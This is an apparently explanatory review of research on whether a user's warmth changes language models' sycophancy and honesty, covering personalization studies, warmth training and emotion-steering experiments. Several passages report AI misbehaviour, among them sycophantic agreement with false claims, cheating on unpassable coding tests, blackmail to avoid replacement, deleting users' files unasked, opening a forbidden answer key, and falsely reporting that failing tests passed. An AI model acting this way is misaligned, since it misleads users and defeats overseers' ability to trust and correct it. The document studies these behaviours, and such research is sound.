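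The case in the fifth row could easily mislead someone who had only logs. Suppose 70% of first answers are good, and users respond warmly to 60% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, as in the easy-and-hard-task example. The second answer would then be good 78.7% of the time after a warm message and 70.2% of the time otherwise, but the experiment would correctly show no effect of tone.

The pattern in the last row would be harder to confirm because researchers would need to show that warmth helps more after a bad answer than after a good one. Detecting a difference between two effects takes roughly four times as many conversations as detecting an average effect of the same size.

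It would be useful to test a third version of the user's reply, a plain request that is neither warm nor curt. If it did as well as the warm one, the ten-point gap in the first row would be due to curtness making the output worse rather than warmth improving it.

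## Does a conversation's history make a model more sycophantic or less honest?

Someone who has built up rapport with an assistant over several months may write to it warmly, but other things will have changed too. The conversations may be longer, and the assistant may have stored a profile of the user. The user may have told it about a divorce or a bad week at work, and has probably disputed some of its answers. The company may also have trained the model to sound warm with everyone. Any of these could make the model more sycophantic, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

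Three papers studied how having information about the user affects a model: *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), and *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026). *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) varied when a user disputes a medical fact. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) changed the model itself, and *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* replies to it.

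| Study | Warm user | Long conversation | Profile | Disclosed emotion | Pushback | Warm model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Kelley and Riedl | – | – | Yes | – | Up to ten rounds | – |
| Ping and colleagues | – | – | – | – | One round | – |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | One sentence | – | – | One sentence | – | Yes |
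| *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* | – | – | – | One sentence | – | Yes |

None of these studies made a user consistently warm over many turns, so none of them tested rapport directly.

### Histories and stored profiles

Jain and colleagues asked 38 US college students to use a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks in place of their usual assistant. The students sent it an average of about 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They adapted the descriptions from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

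The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversation, or with a memory profile that a model had extracted from that conversation. The table gives the share of sycophantic replies with no history, then the change in percentage points.

| Model | No history | Full conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
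| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

The paper gives the largest change, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as "+45%". Because each reply scored either 0 or 1, this means the rate rose by 45 percentage points, from 30% to about 75%. The changes are regression estimates for only eight of the 38 students, those who were neither men nor liberal. Differences by gender and politics weren't statistically significant, but the average change for all 38 students could be somewhat higher or lower.

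In three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from, possibly because the researchers paired the profile with an instruction to personalise the reply. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of knowing about a user from the effect of being told to adapt to them.

Some of the increase did not depend on the user. When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' conversations with unrelated ChatGPT-generated ones of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The increases for GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini are close to those from the students' own conversations. Llama's figures are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude many conversations that made it produce gibberish.

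Knowing the user mattered more when the subject was politics. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely policy explanations matched their own views. Giving the models their conversation history made no significant difference on average. But the better a model could guess a student's politics from the history, the closer its explanations came to that student's views. Each extra point of accuracy, on a five-point scale, added 0.20 points to the rating for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

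Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic only if the model failed to challenge a claim that called for correction or qualification, so justified agreement did not count. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and sent them to 14 models, changing only the text that came before each message.

| Text before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
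|---|---|
| Profile of that user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then 32,000 tokens of that user's conversation | +3.53 |
| Profile, then 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation | +2.42 |
| 32,000 tokens of personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The analytical conversation consisted of unrelated questions and answers about mathematics, science and coding. It slightly reduced sycophancy, so length alone can't explain the increases elsewhere in the table. It also weakened the effect of a preceding profile. Personal conversation increased sycophancy even when it came from a different invented user, which suggests that the models weren't simply adapting to one person's views. This result is perhaps the closest to an effect of rapport, but the personal conversations differed from the analytical ones in subject as well as tone.

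The profile's effect ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the 14 models, so its increase was at most 21.4 points, less than half the 45 that Jain and colleagues found. Their scenarios all involved a user in the wrong, and their profile came with an instruction to personalise, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Neither figure estimates how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

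The user's final message also mattered. With no added profile or history, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found inappropriate agreement in 34.2% of replies to users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% to those who seemed open to it. A friendly user who invites criticism may therefore get more honest answers than an equally friendly one who doesn't.

A profile can also make a model more sympathetic without making it more willing to accept the user's view. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models questions with and without an invented user's profile, then had another model compare the two replies. A result of 50% would mean the profile made no difference.

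On personal advice questions, the reply with the profile was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs and more hesitant or deferential in 70.0%. But it was more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 26.8%, so the profile usually led models to challenge the framing more. In debates, the reply with the profile was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of pairs. Adding neutral text instead of a profile made no significant difference in the one model tested this way.

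Kelley and Riedl suggest that a profile strengthens whatever role the model is playing, making an adviser more independent and a debating partner more accommodating. That fits the results, but the tasks differed in more than the model's role. Accepting someone's framing of a problem differs from being open to their opinion, and only the debates required the model to respond to explicit agreement or disagreement.

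### Pushback is different from length

Ping and colleagues tested five open models on 500 medical questions, in 1.2 million trials. The models gave in to a user's false claim in 6.99% of multi-turn trials and 2.53% of single-turn ones. The multi-turn trials had only two user messages, so these figures don't establish that models become more sycophantic as a conversation goes on.

In the single-turn trials, the user stated the false claim along with the question. In the multi-turn trials, the model answered the question first, and the user then used the same claim to challenge its answer. The main difference was therefore whether the user was disputing an answer the model had already given. To test the effect of conversation length, researchers would need to make the same challenge after two, ten and fifty turns.

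The two rates also count different events. For the multi-turn trials, Ping and colleagues kept only cases where the first answer was correct. This excluded questions the model would have got wrong anyway, which should have lowered the multi-turn rate. The scoring may have raised it. A single-turn reply counted as resisting the claim if it answered the question correctly, but a multi-turn reply counted as giving in if it shifted towards the claim. A partial concession could therefore have counted as giving in only in the multi-turn trials.

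The gap also depended on how the user argued. When the user offered no evidence, the models gave in 8.69% of the time in multi-turn trials, where the user challenged an answer, and 1.99% of the time in single-turn trials, where the claim was part of the opening question. Citing several invented sources lowered the multi-turn rate to 5.67% and raised the single-turn rate to 3.08%. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave in less often in multi-turn trials than in single-turn ones. An earlier study, SycEval, used the same collection of medical questions with other models and found more sycophancy when the false claim came in the opening message.

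Repeated pushback seems to make models more likely to give in. Kelley and Riedl had one copy of an open model, Qwen3 235B, defend a position while another copy argued against it for ten rounds. The defender became more likely to abandon its position as the rounds went on. Giving the defender a profile of its opponent made no significant difference, but the defender gave in more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience.

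*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a study of 266 real people, who either debated a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a statement written by one. People's opinions barely changed, but in the debates the chatbot's position moved towards the user's. It moved further when the chatbot had personal information about the user, and was most likely to change in exchanges where the user told a personal story.

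People who feel rapport with an assistant may well tell it more about themselves, which is one way rapport could increase agreement. But participants chose when to tell their stories, and may have told them when the chatbot was already conceding. Many of the topics also had no correct answer, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children, so moving towards the user's view isn't necessarily dishonest.

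### Using fixed opening messages

It is hard to measure a model's own bias in a live conversation because users influence what the model says. A user who argues strongly for one option may draw out more arguments for it, even from a model that would otherwise have been balanced. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) presents a way around this problem.

In one experiment, 1,510 people faced decisions such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. Over whole conversations, the chatbot was about 14 percentage points more likely to mention an argument to participants who already leaned toward the side it supported. The paper's main figure of 28.7 points is the sum of the gaps for arguments on the two sides of the decision.

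Each conversation began with a default message that described the decision and the participant's leaning. Participants could edit it, but Conlon and Schwardmann also examined the chatbot's replies to the 60 unedited messages, two for each of 30 decisions. No participant could have influenced those replies, yet they showed a gap of 23.4 points on the same measure, so most of the bias was present before users said anything in their own words. The remaining 5.3 points may reflect users' influence, but longer conversations also give a chatbot more chances to mention an argument.

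The single-prompt experiments on politeness avoid users' influence in the same way. Fixed messages are also easy to reuse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 messages to 102 other models, which would be much harder with live conversations.

Biased arguments didn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. Talking to the chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The chatbot's arguments favoured the user's side but still contained useful information, so a sycophancy score based on its replies can't be used as a measure of harm.

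### Models trained to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations. Before and after training, they asked each model questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The average increase ranged from 4.9 to 8.6 points across the tests, so the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract presumably refers to particular models or kinds of message. The researchers also asked some questions with an added sentence about the user's feelings or relationship with the model.

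| What the added sentence expressed | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 7.43 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Happiness, anger or closeness | Not significantly different from 7.43 |

The warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

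Training can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

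The reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat*, argues that the training data caused much of the damage. It trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using one version with warm replies and another with the original replies. If warmth were the problem, the models trained on the original replies should have done better.

The table gives the score after warm training minus the score after training on the original replies, in percentage points. A negative number means warmth made the model worse.

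| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| Honesty under pressure | +8 | +2 | +15 |
| General knowledge | −4 | −4 | +9 |
| Medical knowledge | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Training on warm replies did worse in only four of the 12 comparisons, and never by more than 4 points. Training on the original replies cut Llama's honesty score by 16 points and DeepSeek's by 26, but raised Qwen's by 32. So training small models on these conversations can seriously harm them, whatever the tone.

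This doesn't fully account for the earlier result. The cold models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones, without a similar loss of accuracy. Those three models were larger than the ones in the reply, and their training set was about a tenth the size of the reply's, so they may have been less prone to damage. But the cold rewrite isn't a neutral control, because making replies more direct could improve accuracy and hide some of the harm caused by the data. Neither comparison includes a large model trained on the original replies, which is what's needed.

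The reply is also weak evidence about sycophancy. Before any training, its three models gave the sycophantic answer about 94% to 96% of the time on its test, so they had little room to get worse. It didn't test these warm and original-tone versions with sad users who held false beliefs, where Ibrahim and colleagues found a particularly large effect.

Some of the reply's own results suggest that warmth can do harm. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm lowered its score on general knowledge from 73.2% to 62.0%, and training data can't explain the drop because the model wasn't retrained. But answers had to match a reference closely, so some of the drop may reflect chattier wording.

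In another experiment, the researchers trained the three models on data chosen to match the tests. Training on warm replies lowered honesty scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. Training on replies whose tone varied with the task changed them by −8, +20 and −6 points. The varied replies included firm ones to people with mistaken beliefs, so firmness may explain the better scores more than a lack of warmth does.

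In a more closely matched test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one copy of a small Llama model to earn high scores from an AI judge that favoured a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and another copy with a judge that favoured the opposite. Both copies saw the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain a difference between them. For all 20 values tested, the copy rewarded for the value agreed inappropriately more often, by an average of 2.95 points. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce this result. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

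The evidence suggests that training a model to be warm in every situation can make it less accurate or more sycophantic, but doesn't always. The 7.43-point average probably includes some damage from the training itself, especially in the smallest models. The reply makes a good case for matching tone to the task, but it doesn't show that warmth is harmless.

### From a warm model to a warm user

Training a model to be warm changes how it responds to everyone, including people who write curtly. A user's warmth would have the same effect only if it made the model warmer, and if that in turn made the model more willing to agree:

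user's warmth → model's warmth → agreement with false claims

The training experiments are relevant to the second arrow but don't test the first. A sentence expressing closeness didn't significantly change the accuracy gap between models trained to be warm and the original models, and one expressing admiration or deference narrowed it. Because these results compare two kinds of model, they don't show whether such sentences made an ordinary model more or less accurate.

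Any effect through this route could be very small. If a friendly message made a model warmer by a tenth as much as the training did, and errors rose in proportion, the error rate would increase by about 0.7 percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 8,000 questions, assuming tone changes whether the answer is right in 5.8% of cases, as in the earlier calculation for single prompts.

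A user's emotions have more direct effects, but they are mixed. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat*, emotional sentences raised honesty scores by 5 to 24 points in all six model versions tested, but lowered accuracy on medical reasoning in five of them. The original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. Happy sentences generally lowered accuracy the least, but replies to them were the least likely to be safe, or tied for the least likely. In the experiment described earlier, distressed users also received stronger endorsement of premature decisions, so a higher score on one measure of honesty doesn't rule out more sycophancy on another measure.

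Rapport could still raise approval while lowering honesty, because people can enjoy agreement without knowing whether it is justified. Suppose a user makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. The model agrees with all the true claims and five of the false ones, and corrects the other 15. If the user approves of 90% of the agreements and 50% of the corrections, they will approve of 84 replies. If rapport then leads the model to agree with ten of the false claims instead of five, the user will approve of 86 replies, even though the model endorses twice as many false claims.

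Preference data give some support to the idea that people like agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined pairs of replies in three datasets and found that people preferred the more agreeable reply more often, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, though ties were the most common result. For false claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, so people don't always prefer false reassurance.

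People also seem to want only so much agreement. Greater sycophancy did not increase approval in Naveed and Fain's study, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants rated a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, which was already sycophantic. If rapport does increase approval while reducing honesty, the increase in approval may therefore come from moderate agreement that users don't notice rather than from obvious flattery.

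## Is there a route inside the model by which a user's tone could act?

A user's warmth can affect the reply only through the calculations that produce it, which researchers can observe and alter. In April 2026, a team at Anthropic reported patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to emotions, and showed that changing them changes the model's behaviour. According to Platformer's *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot*, the study "lends scientific weight" to the idea that chatbots work better for people who are nice to them.

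### Finding a direction for an emotion

For each token a language model processes, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space, so that text involving the concept moves the point further in that direction.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters with each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. The direction for an emotion e is

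v_e = average activations for stories about e − average activations across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text. The distance the activations extend along v_e then measures how strongly the model represents that emotion at a given point in a conversation.

A direction found this way might respond only to words typical of an emotion, so the researchers also changed the meaning of a message while keeping almost all its words. In one test, a user cheerfully reports taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg strengthened the "terrified" direction in the model's later layers. In another test, a user says a marriage is going either well or badly, then mentions an anniversary party in identical words. Just before the reply, the "happy"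 direction was stronger when the marriage was going well.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows why such tests are necessary. Averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore context, could also identify emotions in text that never named them. A story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest contains many other words that often appear near "desperate". This objection is weaker against the Tylenol test, where only one digit changed and the early layers showed no clear difference.

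Researchers disagree about whether these patterns should be called emotions. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that they are closer to knowledge about emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything. Either way, a user's tone could act through the patterns if they affect the reply.

### Changing behaviour by steering

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs:

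h′ = h + αLv

Here h is the original activations, L is their typical length, v is the direction scaled to length one, and α is the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. The prompt stays the same, so a reliable difference in the replies must come from the steering.

The researchers steered the model during coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. One task required a function that added up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The test lists all shared a mathematical property, and the model used this property to write a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work for other lists. The study's main result, as reported in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), was that steering towards desperation raised the rate of cheating from 5% to 70%. Steering towards calm lowered the rate.

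In another test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. Steering raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. Goldenberg and Gross attribute the increase to strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" together, so desperation may not account for all of it.

The change didn't always show in the model's wording. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that weakening "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters, but strengthening "desperate" could produce just as much cheating with composed, methodical reasoning.

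Steering towards positive emotions also had drawbacks. Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of the evidence, that steering towards "loving" increased sycophancy. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* reports the same for "happy" and "calm". Steering towards calm therefore made the model cheat less on code but agree more with inaccurate statements. A friendly user might get both effects if their tone did make the model calmer.

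An early version of Claude Mythos, a later Anthropic model, sometimes deleted users' files without asking. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers on both projects, told Platformer that steering the model towards positive emotions made the deletions more likely, while steering it towards negative ones made it more likely to stop and consider whether the action was appropriate.

### What the kindness claim needs

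Lindsey also told Platformer that encouraging Claude models can get them to try harder, but described this as "my anecdotal experience". For kindness to work through these representations, two effects have to occur in sequence:

user's tone → representation → behaviour

The combined effect also has to be large enough to matter in ordinary use. Steering tests only whether the representation affects the output, because the researchers set the representation directly instead of varying the user's tone.

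Sofroniew and colleagues compared how eight user messages affected the representations, but the comparison doesn't isolate tone, because the messages also differed in subject, from losing a job to the shelf life of honey. One message complained that the last response was "completely unhelpful". In all eight cases, the "loving" direction was stronger at the start of the reply than at the end of the user's message. Emotions at those two points were only weakly correlated (0.11), so the model doesn't simply carry the user's mood into its answer.

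The representations were also local, following the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase. The researchers found no lasting mood in the model's activity. A friendly opening could still affect a reply ten turns later, since the model can draw on its activations for earlier text, but rapport wouldn't build up in these representations.

### Failure can produce the same state

In the coding example, the "desperate" direction was weak during the first attempt, grew stronger after each failure and weakened once the cheat had passed the tests. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of failure more directly in three open models. They built a "task badness" direction from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating. They then told each model how many times its fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken.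 The direction grew stronger as the number of failures rose to about ten, but raising the number of seconds had no comparable effect.

Poor output can therefore cause the inner state as well as result from it. A failed answer can also make the user curt:

user's curt tone ← failed answer → "desperation" → next answer

Someone who recorded a model's activations during ordinary conversations would find that curt messages, desperation and cheating occur together, even if the curtness had no effect. As in the worked example with easy and hard tasks, the difficulty of the task could explain the pattern.

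Jhaveri and colleagues rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers seven times or gave it seven neutral replies, then offered it a chance to misbehave. It did so 65% of the time after the rejections and 49% after the neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. The rejections raised the desperation measure by 1.4 standard deviations, and higher desperation predicted more misbehaviour.

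That may not be the whole route from user to behaviour, because the model also learns from a rejection that its answer was wrong, which is a reason to try something else. When the researchers steered the model towards desperation without any rejections, misbehaviour fell slightly, by about as much as it did when they steered in a random direction. Their steering was weak, so desperation may still have contributed, or it may only have been a sign that the model had run out of honest options.

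### Do other models behave the same way, and how large is the effect?

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also steered their three models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated.

| Model and task | "Task badness" weakened | No steering | "Task badness" strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first coding task | 39% | 97% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B, second coding task | – | 41% | 87% |
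| Gemma-4-31B, coding task | 20% | 42% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, programming problems | 4% | 19% | 17% |

Weakening the direction reduced cheating in all three models, although the steering strength varied. Strengthening it raised cheating in two. On another task, where the rules didn't clearly forbid the shortcut, steering had no effect on Gemma. The original result for desperation also held up in Qwen, where weakening that direction cut cheating on the first task from 97% to 64%.

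Doubling the strength of the steering that reduced the state eliminated cheating on Qwen's first task, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

The steering doses for Qwen are much larger than the changes that occur naturally. Over the ten turns before Qwen cheated, "task badness" rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of the activations. The steering in Qwen's rows of the table added or subtracted 25%, roughly ten times that rise. The other two models received smaller doses of 5–12%.

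These results allow a rough estimate of the effect on behaviour. On Qwen's second task, steering at 12.5% raised cheating from 41% to 75%. If the log-odds of cheating rise in proportion to steering strength, the natural rise of 2.3 points over ten turns of mounting failure would increase cheating from 41% to about 48%. If a curt message had a tenth of that effect on the representation, cheating would increase by less than one percentage point. The true increase could be larger, because the researchers steered only one layer, which probably understates the influence of the natural state. The one-tenth figure is also a guess, because the experiment didn't vary the user's tone.

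Related work shows a similar gap between steered and natural states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction for pain in 25 open models. When they steered Qwen 2.5 models along it, the models chose harmful actions, such as deleting a user's photos, in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without steering. But Jhaveri and colleagues point out that conversations that naturally strengthened this direction never led to the harmful choice.

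Pressure applied through a prompt has had less consistent effects than steering. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions. The planned comparison showed no effect of pressure after correction for multiple testing. Three models cheated in 65–86% of runs overall, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. The result for Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be weak evidence about newer Claude models.

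Ozer and Nti then added one sentence telling the models that the specification took priority over the tests. The seven models they tried this on did not cheat in any of 280 runs. For someone who wants to keep a model from cheating on code, a clear instruction like that is much more likely to work than a kind tone.

### The experiment that would join the links

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (Santana and Vico, 2026) came closest to testing the whole route. Santana and Vico gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 50 tasks with a tool that always failed. After the model had made at least five attempts, they sent it one of five messages or none. One was a reassuring first-person message saying that the failure wasn't the model's fault and that it could stop. The others changed that message's content, voice or word order. They recorded how often the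 model gave up and how strongly its activations matched various emotions.

| Message | Gave up | "Desperate" score | "Calm" score | "Resigned" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | – | – | – |
| Technical, impersonal | 8% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Technical, first person | 12% | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 14% | 0.17 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Reassuring, first person | 36% | −0.08 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
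| Reassuring, scrambled words | 8% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Both reassuring messages made the model's activations look calmer and more resigned, but only the first-person one led it to give up much more often. Santana and Vico conclude that the change in inner state wasn't enough to change behaviour. That may be too strong, because the impersonal message lowered the "desperate" score only about half as much as the first-person one did. The first-person message also gave permission more directly, with "You can stop if you want", so the model may simply have acted on that permission. Giving up on a broken tool is sensible, so the result doesn't show that reassurance made the work better or worse.

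A stronger experiment would start with replays in which only the tone of one message changes. Researchers would record the representation just before and during each reply, and score the reply for helpfulness, honesty and sycophancy. They would then run the warm version again while holding the representation at its neutral level:

h_blocked = h_warm + (p_neutral − p_warm)v

where p is how far the activations extend along v. Because the model can rebuild the representation from the text, they would have to repeat the correction at every token of the reply and in several layers.

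Suppose 75% of replies are good after the warm message, 70% after the neutral one, and 71% after the warm message with the representation blocked. Warmth would then have raised quality by five points, four of them through the representation. If blocking made no difference, the benefit must have come by another route, perhaps because the rewrite accidentally made the request clearer. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction would show whether any disturbance of that size lowers quality. The researchers could also send the neutral message and raise the representation to its warm level, which should recover most of the four points if warmth does act through the representation.
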